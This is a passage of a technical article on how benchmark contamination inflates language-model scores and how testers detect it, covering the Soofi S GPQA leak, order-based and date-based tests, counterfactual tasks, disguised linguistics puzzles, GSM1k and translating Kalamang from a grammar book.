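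The "realistic" rate comes from MBPP, a set of beginners' programming exercises that recur all over the web, whereas the search found no duplicates of MuSR. Because the experiment applied that rate to all 125 mysteries, they made up 5% of the training mix. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if a benchmark were as widely duplicated as MBPP. Spiesberger and colleagues add that fine-tuning may not behave like the much larger pretraining runs of leading developers. In the first experiment, they also trained only a small set of added weights, so full training might have a different effect.

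Even so, the result undermines the common precaution of holding back half of a benchmark and comparing scores on the two halves. On MuSR, exposure raised scores on both halves equally, so equal scores don't show that exposure had no effect. In the equation for *S*, duplicates can raise both *r* and *n*, the accuracy on new items, so *n* can overstate how well the model would do on a different kind of task.

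### Reworded science questions in Soofi S

A case from July 2026 shows how such duplicates get into training data and how little trace they leave. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe Soofi S, a model that a German consortium trained on about 27 trillion tokens. They published most of its training data. One part, QA-base, was supposed to contain reworded training questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German. That plan already meant training on the test task, but it should have left out the test questions.

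Soon after the release, outsiders noticed reworded questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, in QA-base. GPQA has no training questions, but its publishers released the whole test as a single file, which the data-sharing site Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The consortium's software used that label and treated the test as training data. An audit found that the same mistake had added three more benchmarks to QA-base, although the consortium had not reported scores on those.

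The developers had tracked the model's scores during the later part of training. On GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, accuracy rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the contaminated data entered the mixture. Over the same period, HumanEval scores rose by 18.3 points and scores on a set of science and mathematics questions rose by 9.0, so the GPQA gain looked ordinary. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the training mixture for that phase. Droste and colleagues concede that they could not have distinguished this slow inflation from real progress by watching the scores.

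Nobody knows how much of the 11-point rise came from the leaked questions. Before the leak was discovered, The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that the German training recipe had raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 9.6 points over a comparable Nvidia model. The consortium has since withdrawn its GPQA results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison.

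It now also checks each dataset against a list of approved training questions and searches the final mixture for n-gram overlap with its tests. The approved list would have stopped this leak, but the n-gram search probably would not have, because the leaked questions were paraphrases and machine translations. According to The Decoder, a separate evaluation on withheld questions confirmed the model's results, but the company that ran it, Ellamind, belongs to the consortium.

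### Signs of familiarity in a closed model

Outsiders could find the GPQA questions only because the training data was public. With a closed model, they have to infer from its output whether a given text was in the training data, which is called membership inference. One common score averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a passage, on the theory that a model should give very low probability to few tokens in a text it was trained on. If the score exceeds a threshold, the tester concludes that the passage was in the training data.

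It is hard to tell from predictability whether a text was in the training data, because a model also finds conventional text predictable and may have met a given document only once among trillions of tokens. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods of this kind on models with public training data. In most settings, the methods barely beat guessing. Some apparent successes arose because the unseen texts were newer than the seen ones, so the methods had picked up differences in date rather than whether the model had trained on the text.

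A stricter test is whether a model can produce something it would be unlikely to know without having seen it in training. Li and Flanigan gave models the inputs of test items from Spider, a benchmark for translating questions into database queries, and checked whether the outputs matched the published answers word for word. Across their models, the number of exact matches had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy, which they took as strong evidence of contamination.

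An exact match is convincing evidence that a model has seen the benchmark when there are many good ways to write the answer. But a simple database query often has one obvious form. Many programmers would write the same line to count the singers in a table. Better models would therefore produce more exact matches even if they had never seen the benchmark, which would create some correlation between exact matches and accuracy.

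These methods also search for particular strings, so they are unlikely to reveal that a model trained on semantic duplicates, as Spiesberger and colleagues point out.

### A test based on the order of questions

A more rigorous method examines the order of a benchmark's questions rather than the questions themselves. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that this order is arbitrary in many benchmarks. A model that has never seen the file should therefore assign the published order no higher probability than any other, but one that trained on the file may have memorised which question follows which.

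The tester joins all the questions into one long text in the published order and records the log-probability that the model gives it. The tester then shuffles the questions many times and scores each shuffled version in the same way. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles scoring at least as high as the published order) / (number of shuffles + 1)

Suppose that a tester makes 99 shuffles and four of them score at least as high as the published order. Then *p* = (1 + 4) / (99 + 1) = 0.05. If none do, *p* = 1/100 = 0.01. For a model that has not seen the file, the published order is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 versions, so it would come first only 1% of the time. (Oren and colleagues count only the shuffles that score strictly higher, which makes a difference only when scores tie.)

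With 99 shuffles, *p* can never fall below 0.01, however thoroughly the model has memorized the file. This limits anyone checking many benchmarks, because testing 20 clean ones at a threshold of 0.05 produces one false alarm on average, and a much lower threshold would require far more shuffles.

Oren and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting the file into sections, for example 50, and shuffling the questions within each one. For each section, they take the log-probability of the published order and subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions. If the model has not seen the file, these differences should average zero, and a standard t-test checks whether their average is above zero. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 5, the test statistic is 2 / (5/√50) = 2.83 and *p* is about 0.003. If the average is 5 with the same standard deviation, the statistic is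 7.07 and *p* is about three in a billion, without needing billions of shuffles.

The researchers tested the method's sensitivity by training a model with 1.4 billion weights on 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, with ten test sets planted in the data. Most of the sets had around 1,000 questions, and each appeared between one and 100 times. The method gave p-values close to zero for every set that appeared at least ten times, and it sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. The researchers also applied it to four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

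Those four results are weaker evidence than a positive result would have been. The method detects a file only if it stayed in order during training. It would probably have missed the GPQA questions in Soofi S, because the consortium had reworded them and shuffled its training data. It also requires the model's probabilities for a given text, which many commercial services do not provide. Finally, the published order must be arbitrary. If the questions run from easy to hard, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen the file.

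### Comparing tasks from before and after the cutoff

Another approach uses only the model's scores and the tasks' publication dates. If a model does much better on tasks published before its training cutoff than on equally difficult tasks published afterwards, having seen the earlier tasks in training may explain the gap.

Li and Flanigan applied this to 12 models with training data from 2019 to 2022, including several versions of GPT-3 and Meta's first LLaMA. They used classification tasks and counted how often a model beat the majority baseline, the score from always choosing the most common label. The models beat it far more often on older tasks. On newer tasks where the researchers could not get a model to reproduce training examples, the models rarely beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

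Newer tasks may be harder, so Li and Flanigan removed some that were known to be difficult for language models. They also checked that conventional models, trained separately for each task, did equally well on old and new ones. But there were only three or four newer tasks for each of the later models, so a few unusual datasets could have strongly influenced the results.

A publication date can also mislead. FOMC, one of these tasks, is a financial dataset released after the GPT-3 models' training cutoff, yet later GPT-3 models did well on it. Its creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before publication, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI used those inputs to update its models.

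A second model with an earlier training cutoff can help separate exposure from difficulty. Suppose that model A trained on text up to the end of 2024 and scores 70% on problems from 2023 and 50% on problems from 2025. Model B, whose training data ends in 2022, scores 60% and 52%. B could not have trained on either set, so its 8-point drop suggests that the later problems are harder. A's drop is 12 points larger, which is a rough estimate of how much exposure raised its score on the 2023 problems. The estimate assumes that the change in difficulty affects both models equally.

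Current date-based tests keep collecting new material because newer models may have trained on the older material. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench use recently released questions and programming problems. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measures how well models predict newly published text. Its latest version tests 80 models on 7,000 samples from July 2026, including news, fiction, scientific papers and code.

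The score rests on a link between prediction and compression. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1/4 takes two bits to encode, and one with a probability of 1/2 takes one. The compression rate compares the total with the original size of the text:

compression rate = 100 × (−Σ log<sub>2</sub> *p*(token)) / (8 × number of bytes)

A text of 1,000 bytes takes up 8,000 bits, so a model that encodes it in 800 bits has a compression rate of 10%. A lower rate is better. Averaged over the 14 categories of text, Google's Gemma-4-31B had a rate of 6.00% and the smaller Qwen3-8B had a rate of 6.80%.

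Models can't have memorised documents published after their training ended, but new documents contain a lot of old material. Gemma-4-31B compressed new C++ code to 3.2% of its size and new English fiction to 9.2%, probably in part because programmers reuse so much standard code. Tan and colleagues accept that using recent documents does not by itself rule out overlap with the training data.

They also measured how prediction improves within a document. On long scientific papers, Qwen3-8B's compression rate fell by 1.7 percentage points between the second kilobyte and the stretch from 16 to 32 kilobytes. If the model has never seen the paper, this fall may mean it is using what it has just read. Later pages may also be easier to predict, but that alone would not explain why two other models of similar size improved by different amounts, 1.8 and 1.3 points, on the same papers.

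In tests of problem-solving, a recent date shows that a problem's wording is new, but not that its method is. Most of the CodeForces duplicates in the Olmo 3 data used the same algorithm for a different problem, and a contest problem written today may well use an algorithm that has appeared in thousands of earlier problems.

### Tracing an answer back to documents

Exposure does not show that the model relied on what it had seen. Training data attribution tries to identify the documents that made a particular answer more likely. In principle, one could remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changed, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

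influence ≈ ∇log *p*(answer)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇log *p*(document)

Each ∇ term (a gradient) is a list with one number for every weight. It gives the direction to adjust the weights to make that text more likely. A document has a large positive influence when adjustments that make it more likely also make the answer more likely. *H* describes how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move in each direction, so its inverse reduces the effect of changes that would raise that loss sharply. For a model with billions of weights, *H* is far too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

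Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They ranked documents from a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens by their influence on the models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical problems. For the factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and answers to different questions depended mostly on different documents.

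For the mathematical problems, however, the most influential documents usually contained neither the final answer nor the intermediate results. Many of them showed how to solve that type of problem, with a formula or code. A document that influenced a model's response to one problem also tended to influence its responses to others of the same type, as one would expect if the models had learned a general method from it.

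If this is right, a model can depend heavily on its training data without having seen the answer. A tester who searched the data for the answer would then find nothing, and might wrongly conclude that the model had learned the method from the prompt. The study is limited, however, because influence functions only approximate the effect of removing a document. Its sample of 2.5 billion tokens is also a small part of a pretraining corpus, so documents outside it may have mattered more.

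### How much an empty search is worth

A search can show that a question should be excluded from the test far more easily than it can show that the question is safe to use. If the judge is right about a match, the training data contained the task or a way to solve it, although the match does not prove that the model used it. If the search finds nothing, how strong that evidence is depends on how much the search would have missed. Li and Flanigan likewise say that searching the data, extracting examples and membership inference give reliable positive results but miss a lot.

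Suppose that a tester initially gives a 50% chance that the training data contained a semantic duplicate of a certain question. All the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried caught 11% of the CodeForces duplicates between them. If a search of that quality finds nothing, the probability of exposure falls only to

(0.5 × 0.89) / (0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5) = 0.47

Even a search that found 70% of duplicates would leave it at 0.23.

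## Altering familiar tasks so that recall fails

A search of the training data can rarely rule out that a model has seen a question. Testers can instead change the task so that having seen it helps less. They take a task the model does well and alter something it could have memorised, without changing the reasoning required. A model that works out its answers should do about as well as before, while one that recalls them should do worse. In the equation for *S*, the alteration pushes *e*, the share of items the model has already seen, towards zero, so the score on the altered task estimates *n*.

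Most alterations are of four kinds:

| What changes | Familiar version | Altered version | What the model can still reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | A glowing film review is "positive" | The same review is "@" | Its ability to tell glowing reviews from harsh ones |
| A rule | 45 + 38 = 83 | In base 9, 45 + 38 = 84 | The method of adding column by column |
| Symbols or spelling | Turkish *evsiz* means "homeless" | *okmup* means "homeless" | General knowledge of how languages build words |
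| Numbers and names | James writes 3 pages to 2 friends twice a week; how many pages a year? | Amina writes 5 pages to 4 friends twice a week; how many pages a year? | The entire method of solution |

None of these changes leaves the model with nothing to reuse, and new numbers are the weakest of the four.

### Random and arbitrary labels

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) used altered labels to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They gave models solved examples with three kinds of label, which the table illustrates using made-up film reviews.

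| Review in the prompt | True labels | Random labels | Abstract labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish | positive | negative | 1 |
| I wanted my money back | negative | negative | 0 |
| Dull and far too long | negative | positive | 0 |
| The year's best film | positive | positive | 1 |

Random labels don't show which reviews are positive, but the reviews and the two label words still show that the task is to judge sentiment. A model that does better than chance with such a prompt must have recognised the task and used what it learned in training. With abstract labels, the prompt contains no instructions, and the model has to learn from the examples which label goes with which kind of review. Pan and colleagues randomly chose a new pairing of labels and sentiments for every prompt, because even the label "0" was somewhat associated with "negative".

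The experiment covered 16 classification datasets and three families of models: GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA and OPT. The models had between 350 million and 175 billion weights. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as the models grew and as the prompts got longer. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 percentage points with eight examples.

With abstract labels, small models gained almost nothing from extra examples, while the largest kept improving and, with 32 examples, did much better than they had with random labels. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to match their accuracy with true labels. The largest LLaMA model also improved but did not reach its accuracy with true labels. Pan and colleagues concluded that small models can recognise tasks, but that only large ones learn new pairings from the prompt.

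Neither measure fully isolates the ability it is named after. Lin and Lee found that random labels can also mislead a model when prompts are longer, so the line may be flat because large models recognize tasks better but are also harmed more by the labels. The abstract-label score also depends on how easily the model can tell the inputs apart. It rose more slowly on datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another than on sentiment datasets. Pan and colleagues also concede that a model may be mapping the new labels back to concepts from pretraining, which one could call an advanced form of recognition.

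Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, applied these tests to open models at 17 checkpoints during pretraining. They counted task recognition and task learning as competing whenever one rose by more than a percentage point from one checkpoint to the next and the other fell by more than one. They measured the intensity of the competition as the loss divided by the gain, so a four-point gain in task learning and a two-point loss in recognition would give an intensity of 0.5.

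All eight training runs that Wang and colleagues compared showed some competition between the two abilities, and a few showed it more than half the time. In a family of models that differed only in size, competition began earlier in the larger models but was generally less intense. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger network has room for both abilities. More training data delayed the competition. Models with more intense competition on average tended to have lower few-shot accuracy at the end of training (a correlation of −0.59).

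This is modest evidence of a real trade-off. Two accuracies that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time, and a correlation across so few models could easily arise by chance. It is clearer that the two abilities usually peak at different times. When Wang and colleagues combined the predictions of the checkpoint best at recognition with those of the checkpoint best at learning, accuracy improved. So if a new version of a model does better on ordinary few-shot prompts, the tester still doesn't know which ability improved.

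### Changing a rule

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules but kept the labels. They call the result a counterfactual task. They treat a task as a function that turns an input into an answer under certain conditions, such as base 10 for addition. Changing the conditions changes the answers, but the general procedure stays the same.

They built 11 such tasks and tested four models of the time, including GPT-4, with prompts that stated the rule but gave no examples. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy (%) on some of these tasks when it was prompted to think step by step.

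| Task and changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting what a Python program prints, with list positions counted from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Logical deduction, from premises that contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Giving the coordinates of objects, with north and south swapped | 98.0 | 71.0 | 100 |
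| The same task, with the map turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Naming a note in a famous melody, in another key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET, with one rule inverted | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

A model might score badly because it ignored or misread the new rule, so Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question whose answer depends on that rule. The last column shows the scores on this question. For base 9, they asked for the next whole number. The number after 18, for example, is 20, because base 9 has no digit 9. GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly but only 39% of the sums. In chess, it always gave the new positions of the knights and bishops correctly, but on the main task it barely beat the 50% expected from guessing.

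Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures tied to the usual rules. The models still beat guessing on most changed tasks, and models that did well under the usual rule tended to do well under the new one. The paper describes reasoning and reciting as a continuum.

The strongest evidence for recall comes from comparing altered versions of a task with each other. Adding in base 8 is about as hard as adding in base 9, but base 8 is much more common in computing. Without working step by step, GPT-4 got 82% of sums right in base 8 and 23% in base 9. It placed 26% of guitar chords correctly in drop-D, a popular alternative tuning, and between 10% and 24% in four rarer tunings.

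A few worked examples in the prompt closed much of the gap. GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 39% with no examples to 67% with two and 88% with 16, while its accuracy in base 10 stayed near 100%. Wu and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained, but the rise is just as important for judging what a model can learn from a prompt. Some of the rise may be recognition, since training data surely contains some base-9 arithmetic. But in base 11, one example lowered accuracy from 57% to 26%, and accuracy recovered only with further examples.

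### Artificial alphabets and nonsense instructions

Tasks like these still contain familiar words and numbers, which may trigger stored knowledge. De Wynter, whose formal definition of learning came up earlier, removed as much natural language as possible from the data. In one task, the model has to decide whether the second half of a string reverses the first, as in

> gfx % chtte # chtte % gfx

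The study covered nine tasks and four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. Prompts contained up to 100 examples. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that had learned the true rule should score at most about 95%.

Some prompts had random words in place of the task description, with sentences such as "Every zumpus is a shumpus". The table gives the models' highest average accuracy with any ordinary style of prompt, then with these nonsense instructions. The last column shows the best result from three conventional machine-learning methods, where de Wynter tested them. Some averages leave out Mixtral, which could not fit the longest prompts.

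| Task | Ordinary prompts | Nonsense instructions | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| Is the second half the reverse of the first? | 61% | 51% | 72% |
| Do these operations on a stack of symbols give this result? | 73% | 56% | 72% |
| Is this vending-machine balance right? | 81% | 78% | 84% |
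| Does this path visit every point of a graph once? | 89% | 68% | not tested |
| Do these moves fill the gap in a path through a maze? | 77% | 74% | not tested |
| Do these moves solve the maze? | 63% | 54% | not tested |
| What is the vending-machine balance? | 16% | 8% | not tested |

Guessing would score about 50% on every task except the last. De Wynter emphasises that scores with nonsense instructions caught up with scores with ordinary ones as the number of examples grew. In four tasks, the best scores under the two conditions were within three points of each other, so the examples alone could teach the models whatever they learned. The other tasks fit this account less well. Without a meaningful description, the models were close to guessing on the reversal task and scored 21 points lower on the graph task.

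De Wynter then made the test data less like the examples, in some tasks by making the strings much longer. The longest test strings in the reversal task averaged more than six times the length of those that resembled the examples. Accuracy fell for every ordinary style of prompt, and fell most for prompts with worked steps, which had given the best results in four tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a weak form of learning that picks up regularities in the examples and often misses the underlying rule. But longer strings also require more steps, so the added difficulty may explain part of the fall.

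Conventional methods beat the language models' average on three of the five tasks where de Wynter tested them, but this comparison also needs care because they trained on 2,000 examples, while the language models had at most 100. Pretraining matters even for artificial strings, since a randomly initialised language model produced gibberish and scored zero on every task it was tested on.

Artificial alphabets make it unlikely that a model has seen a given string, but counting zeros and reversing strings are standard computer science exercises, so a model may still recognise the problem. De Wynter considers contamination a possible reason for the high score on "abcabb", which uses ordinary letters. The study also left out reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. De Wynter expects them to do better but still perform inconsistently across tasks.

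### Disguising a language

Puzzles from linguistics competitions seem well suited to testing learning from a prompt. They give words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver has to infer the grammar and translate new ones. The solver doesn't need to know the language, but a model that already knows it can translate without inferring the grammar from the examples.

In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the spelling of the languages in 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. This is difficult because the new spelling must preserve the pattern that the solver has to find. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" depends on the last vowel before it. It is *-siz* after *e* or *i* (*evsiz*, "homeless") and *-suz* after *o* or *u* (*tuzsuz*, "unsalted"), with two more forms for the other vowels.

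Suppose a disguise swaps the vowel pair *e*, *i* with the pair *o*, *u* and replaces *v*, *t*, *s* and *z* with *k*, *l*, *m* and *p*. The two words become *okmup* and *lipmip*. The ending still depends on the vowel before it, so the same reasoning solves the puzzle, but knowing Turkish no longer helps. A swap that split up the vowel pairs could make the puzzle unsolvable, so the researchers wrote rules for each puzzle by hand, and a program then generated up to six disguised versions of it. Two medallists from the international competition checked a sample and found that the same steps still led to the answers.

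The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles, but none scored above 48% on the disguised ones. GPT-5, released in 2025, did best, with 81% on the easiest disguised puzzles and 31% on the hardest. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are better evidence about the method than about what current models can do.

A control test confirmed that disguising the puzzles blocks recall. Without the information needed to solve them, GPT-4o still got 8% of the answers right on the original puzzles, but only 2% on the disguised ones. In one of the original puzzles, it produced a correct Welsh sentence.

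The researchers also tested models on puzzles from the 2025 competition before they were published, and disguising these puzzles lowered scores too. The models can't have memorised them, so at least part of the drop must have another cause, probably that the disguise made the models less able to use their knowledge of the languages. Consistent with this, scores generally fell more in languages with plenty of training text.

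### New numbers and newly written problems

The mildest alteration keeps a problem's wording but changes the names and numbers. Researchers have often done this with GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) is the best-known example, and Khouja and colleagues cite it as evidence that small changes to a problem can sharply reduce a model's accuracy.

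Later results were more mixed. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) separated errors of logic from errors of arithmetic and compared the original problems with versions that had slightly different numbers. On the new versions, logical errors were 6 percentage points more common for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 4 points more common for Mistral 7B, but 2 points less common for two other small models. The difference for GPT-4o was only about 1 point.

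Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that a template can cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. They had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. Some models, especially in Microsoft's Phi and the Mistral families, did up to 8% worse on the new set. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, did about equally well on both sets.

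The study is a good model for ruling out added difficulty. Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets on number of steps and size of answers, then checked the match in three ways. When they hid one new problem among four old ones, people picked it out 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two older models that had not trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

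Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to lose more accuracy on the new set, which suggests partial memorisation. But even the models that lost the most accuracy could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2 lost 6% and still solved more than half of them.

### Other reasons for a drop

Few studies match difficulty this well, and without that matching, a drop in score is weak evidence of recall. Even changing the numbers can make a problem harder. Amina's letters come to 5 × 4 × 2 × 52 = 2,080 pages a year, whereas James's come to 624, and *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* found that arithmetic errors became steadily more common as numbers grew. A tester can keep the answers similar in size or, as that study did, count logical errors separately.

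Sometimes the altered task contains an extra step. GPT-4 named 64.3% of notes correctly when melodies were in C major and 44.9% in other keys. Wu and colleagues note that a model, like many musicians, might first recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it. If GPT-4 did this, transposing correctly 70% of the time would account for the whole drop, since 0.643 × 0.70 = 0.45. It scored 94.3% on the comprehension check, which asked for notes of the new scale. If it transposed recalled notes just as accurately, its expected score would be 0.643 × 0.943 = 61%, and the extra step would explain only a small part of the drop. But transposing may well be harder than naming the notes of a scale, and the experiment did not measure how accurately GPT-4 transposes.

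A human comparison can help show how much harder the altered task is. Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned 172 people to original or disguised versions of six fairly easy puzzles, and performance was 5.7% lower on the disguised ones. Disguise therefore lowers performance even among people who probably did not know the languages. The best models' scores fell by about 11 points, but the difference between the two drops can't simply be attributed to recall, because the models faced all 82 puzzles, many of them much harder.

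A model may also be able to follow a new rule but slip back into the old one. GPT-4's 9% on the rotated map is hard to explain any other way, because the model placed objects almost perfectly on a normal map and always named the new directions correctly. PaLM-2 did worse than GPT-4 on the normal map but scored 91% on the rotated one. Wu and colleagues mention that the two models may have trained on different data, and cite evidence that larger models sometimes rely more on their training when a prompt contradicts it.

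Such interference comes from training, but it doesn't show that the model can't learn the rule. Testers can look for it in the wrong answers. If most of the wrong base-9 sums are correct in base 10, the model is still adding in base 10. Testers can also give the changed operation a new symbol, such as ⋆ instead of +. If accuracy recovers, the old symbol was probably triggering the old rule. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because the new symbol also removes the hint that the task resembles addition.

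Wu and colleagues accept that people, too, might do worse under changed rules when time is short, but they expect people to manage with enough time to reason and revise. They did not test this. The nearest equivalent for a model is to reason for longer before it answers, which made a large difference on the disguised language puzzles. Claude 3.7 scored 44% with extended reasoning and 30% without it, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 31% at its high reasoning setting and 13% at its low one. When a model must answer briefly, a drop in its score on altered tasks may therefore overstate how much it depends on recall.

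### When the score does not drop

Equal scores are no easier to interpret, because the altered version may also have been in the training data. Wu and colleagues did not assume that their changed rules were absent from it. In their map task, swapping north and south usually lowered scores the least, and PaLM-2's score rose from 84% to 95%. They point out that some programming libraries draw graphs with the vertical axis upside down, so the models may have seen this change in training. They also published their test items and the models' responses, and later models may have been trained on them. A current model that adds perfectly in base 9 may have learned to do so from material like this.

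Some alterations are also easy to undo. Wu and colleagues made premises contradict common sense by replacing words, for instance turning a statement about dogs into one about headphones. A model could change "headphones" back to "dogs", recall the original problem and give the stored answer. The researchers suspect that this partly explains why scores stayed fairly high on the logic task. The same shortcut doesn't work when the number base changes, because replacing words can't turn a base-9 sum into a base-10 sum.

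A model that has memorised the original questions can still score as well on new ones if it is good enough to solve them. Zhang and colleagues think this is the more likely reason the leading models did as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only model in its family with no sign of a drop, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. In the equation for *S*, if *r* equals *n*, the score equals *n* whatever the value of *e*. Equal scores therefore suggest that exposure isn't inflating the result, which is enough for someone who only wants to predict how the model will do on similar problems, but they don't show whether the model learned to solve such problems from the prompt or in training.

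Testers can at least keep the exact altered items out of a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues initially kept GSM1k private, and a tester with a set of rules like those for the language puzzles can generate new spellings after a model's release. But a developer could train a model on thousands of other puzzles disguised in the same way, and its accuracy might then drop very little on a new disguise.

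## Testing on invented rules and little-documented languages

Disguised puzzles and sums in base 9 are still versions of tasks that a model may know well. Instead of adapting a familiar task, a tester can use the prompt to teach the model something new, such as the rules of an invented game, and ask questions that depend on it.

Testers can invent this material, but an invented legal system will still have statutes, courts and precedents. They can edit something real, for instance by changing a scientific definition, but the model may still use the original, as GPT-4 did with the rotated map. Or they can find real material that hardly anyone has written about, such as the grammar of a small language or the manual for a product that came out last week. Real material makes the test more realistic, but the tester can rarely be sure that none of it was in the training data.

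A good score on such questions is weak evidence that a model learned from the prompt unless the model is also tested with all the teaching material removed. This no-context control has to keep the instructions on how to answer, since a model that already knows the subject may otherwise fail only because it doesn't know the expected answer format.

If the score falls without the material, something in it helped, but the tester doesn't yet know which part. A model given the rules of a game and three sample matches may have ignored the rules and imitated the matches. To find out, the tester deletes the rules in one run and the matches in another, then compares those scores with the scores for the full prompt and for the prompt with neither. All four scores are needed because the parts can overlap. If the rules and the matches both show how a piece moves, deleting either one may not lower the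 score, and a tester who looked only at the deletions would conclude that neither part had taught the model anything.

### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with few speakers and very little written text. Linguists documented it only recently, in a dictionary, a collection of texts and a 500-page grammar with more than 1,000 translated example sentences. In *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues put the grammar in language models' prompts and asked the models to translate short sentences between Kalamang and English. They concluded that models could learn to do this from the book.

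A grammar book contains both explanations, such as how to mark the object of a verb, and translated sentences, and a model could be using either. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested each separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which could take in the whole book at once, and combined the original test's two sets of 50 sentences into one set of 100.

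They scored the translations with chrF++, which compares a model's translation with a human one. It counts the short sequences that the two share, namely runs of one to six characters, single words and pairs of words. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's sequences that also occur in the human translation. Recall, *R*, is the share of the human translation's sequences that the model produced. With both averaged over the eight kinds of sequence, the score is

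chrF++ = 100 × 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

which gives more weight to recall. For example, *bal se sorat na* is Kalamang for "the dog ate the fish", and the ending *-at* marks the fish as the object. A model that forgets the ending and writes *bal se sor na* has a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.59, so it scores 61. The measure therefore gives a good deal of credit for the right words with the wrong grammar. Even a hopeless translation usually earns a few points, because some letters and short sequences match by chance.

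The table shows Gemini's scores with different material in the prompt.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's example sentences and word pairs | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences, tidied up, with word-by-word analyses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
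| A list of 3,813 words and their translations | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five example sentences for each word to be translated | about 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Gemini's scores without any material confirm that it knew little or no Kalamang, so nearly all of its ability to translate came from the prompt, mostly from the example sentences. Deleting these from the book lowered the score by 11.8 points for translation into Kalamang and 6.9 for translation into English. Deleting the explanations, which make up four fifths of the text, lowered the score into Kalamang by 3.6 points and did not lower the score into English.

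The explanations alone raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 11.0 to 22.6, but Aycock and colleagues argue that the words they contain could account for this gain without any learning from grammar. For each version of the prompt, they counted how many of the distinct words in the test sentences appeared in it. Scores were higher when the prompt contained more of these words, and this relationship was enough to account for the results of every version, including the whole book's 3.6-point advantage over its examples. The length of the prompt made no detectable difference.

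That analysis compares only a modest number of prompts on 100 sentences, so it can't rule out that the explanations help a little. The last row of the table is more persuasive. For that row, a program picked five example sentences for each word in the test sentence by looking for similar strings of letters. These prompts contained no explanations and were less than a hundredth as long as the book, yet they scored 4.5 points higher than the book when translating into Kalamang.

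Looking up words explains only part of these scores. A program that only replaced each word with its dictionary translation scored 18.9 when translating into Kalamang, so Gemini must also have chosen between meanings, ordered words or copied endings from similar sentences. It learned what Kalamang words mean from the prompt, which is task learning, much as models learned which label went with "foo". There is little sign that it learned the grammar from the linguist's description.

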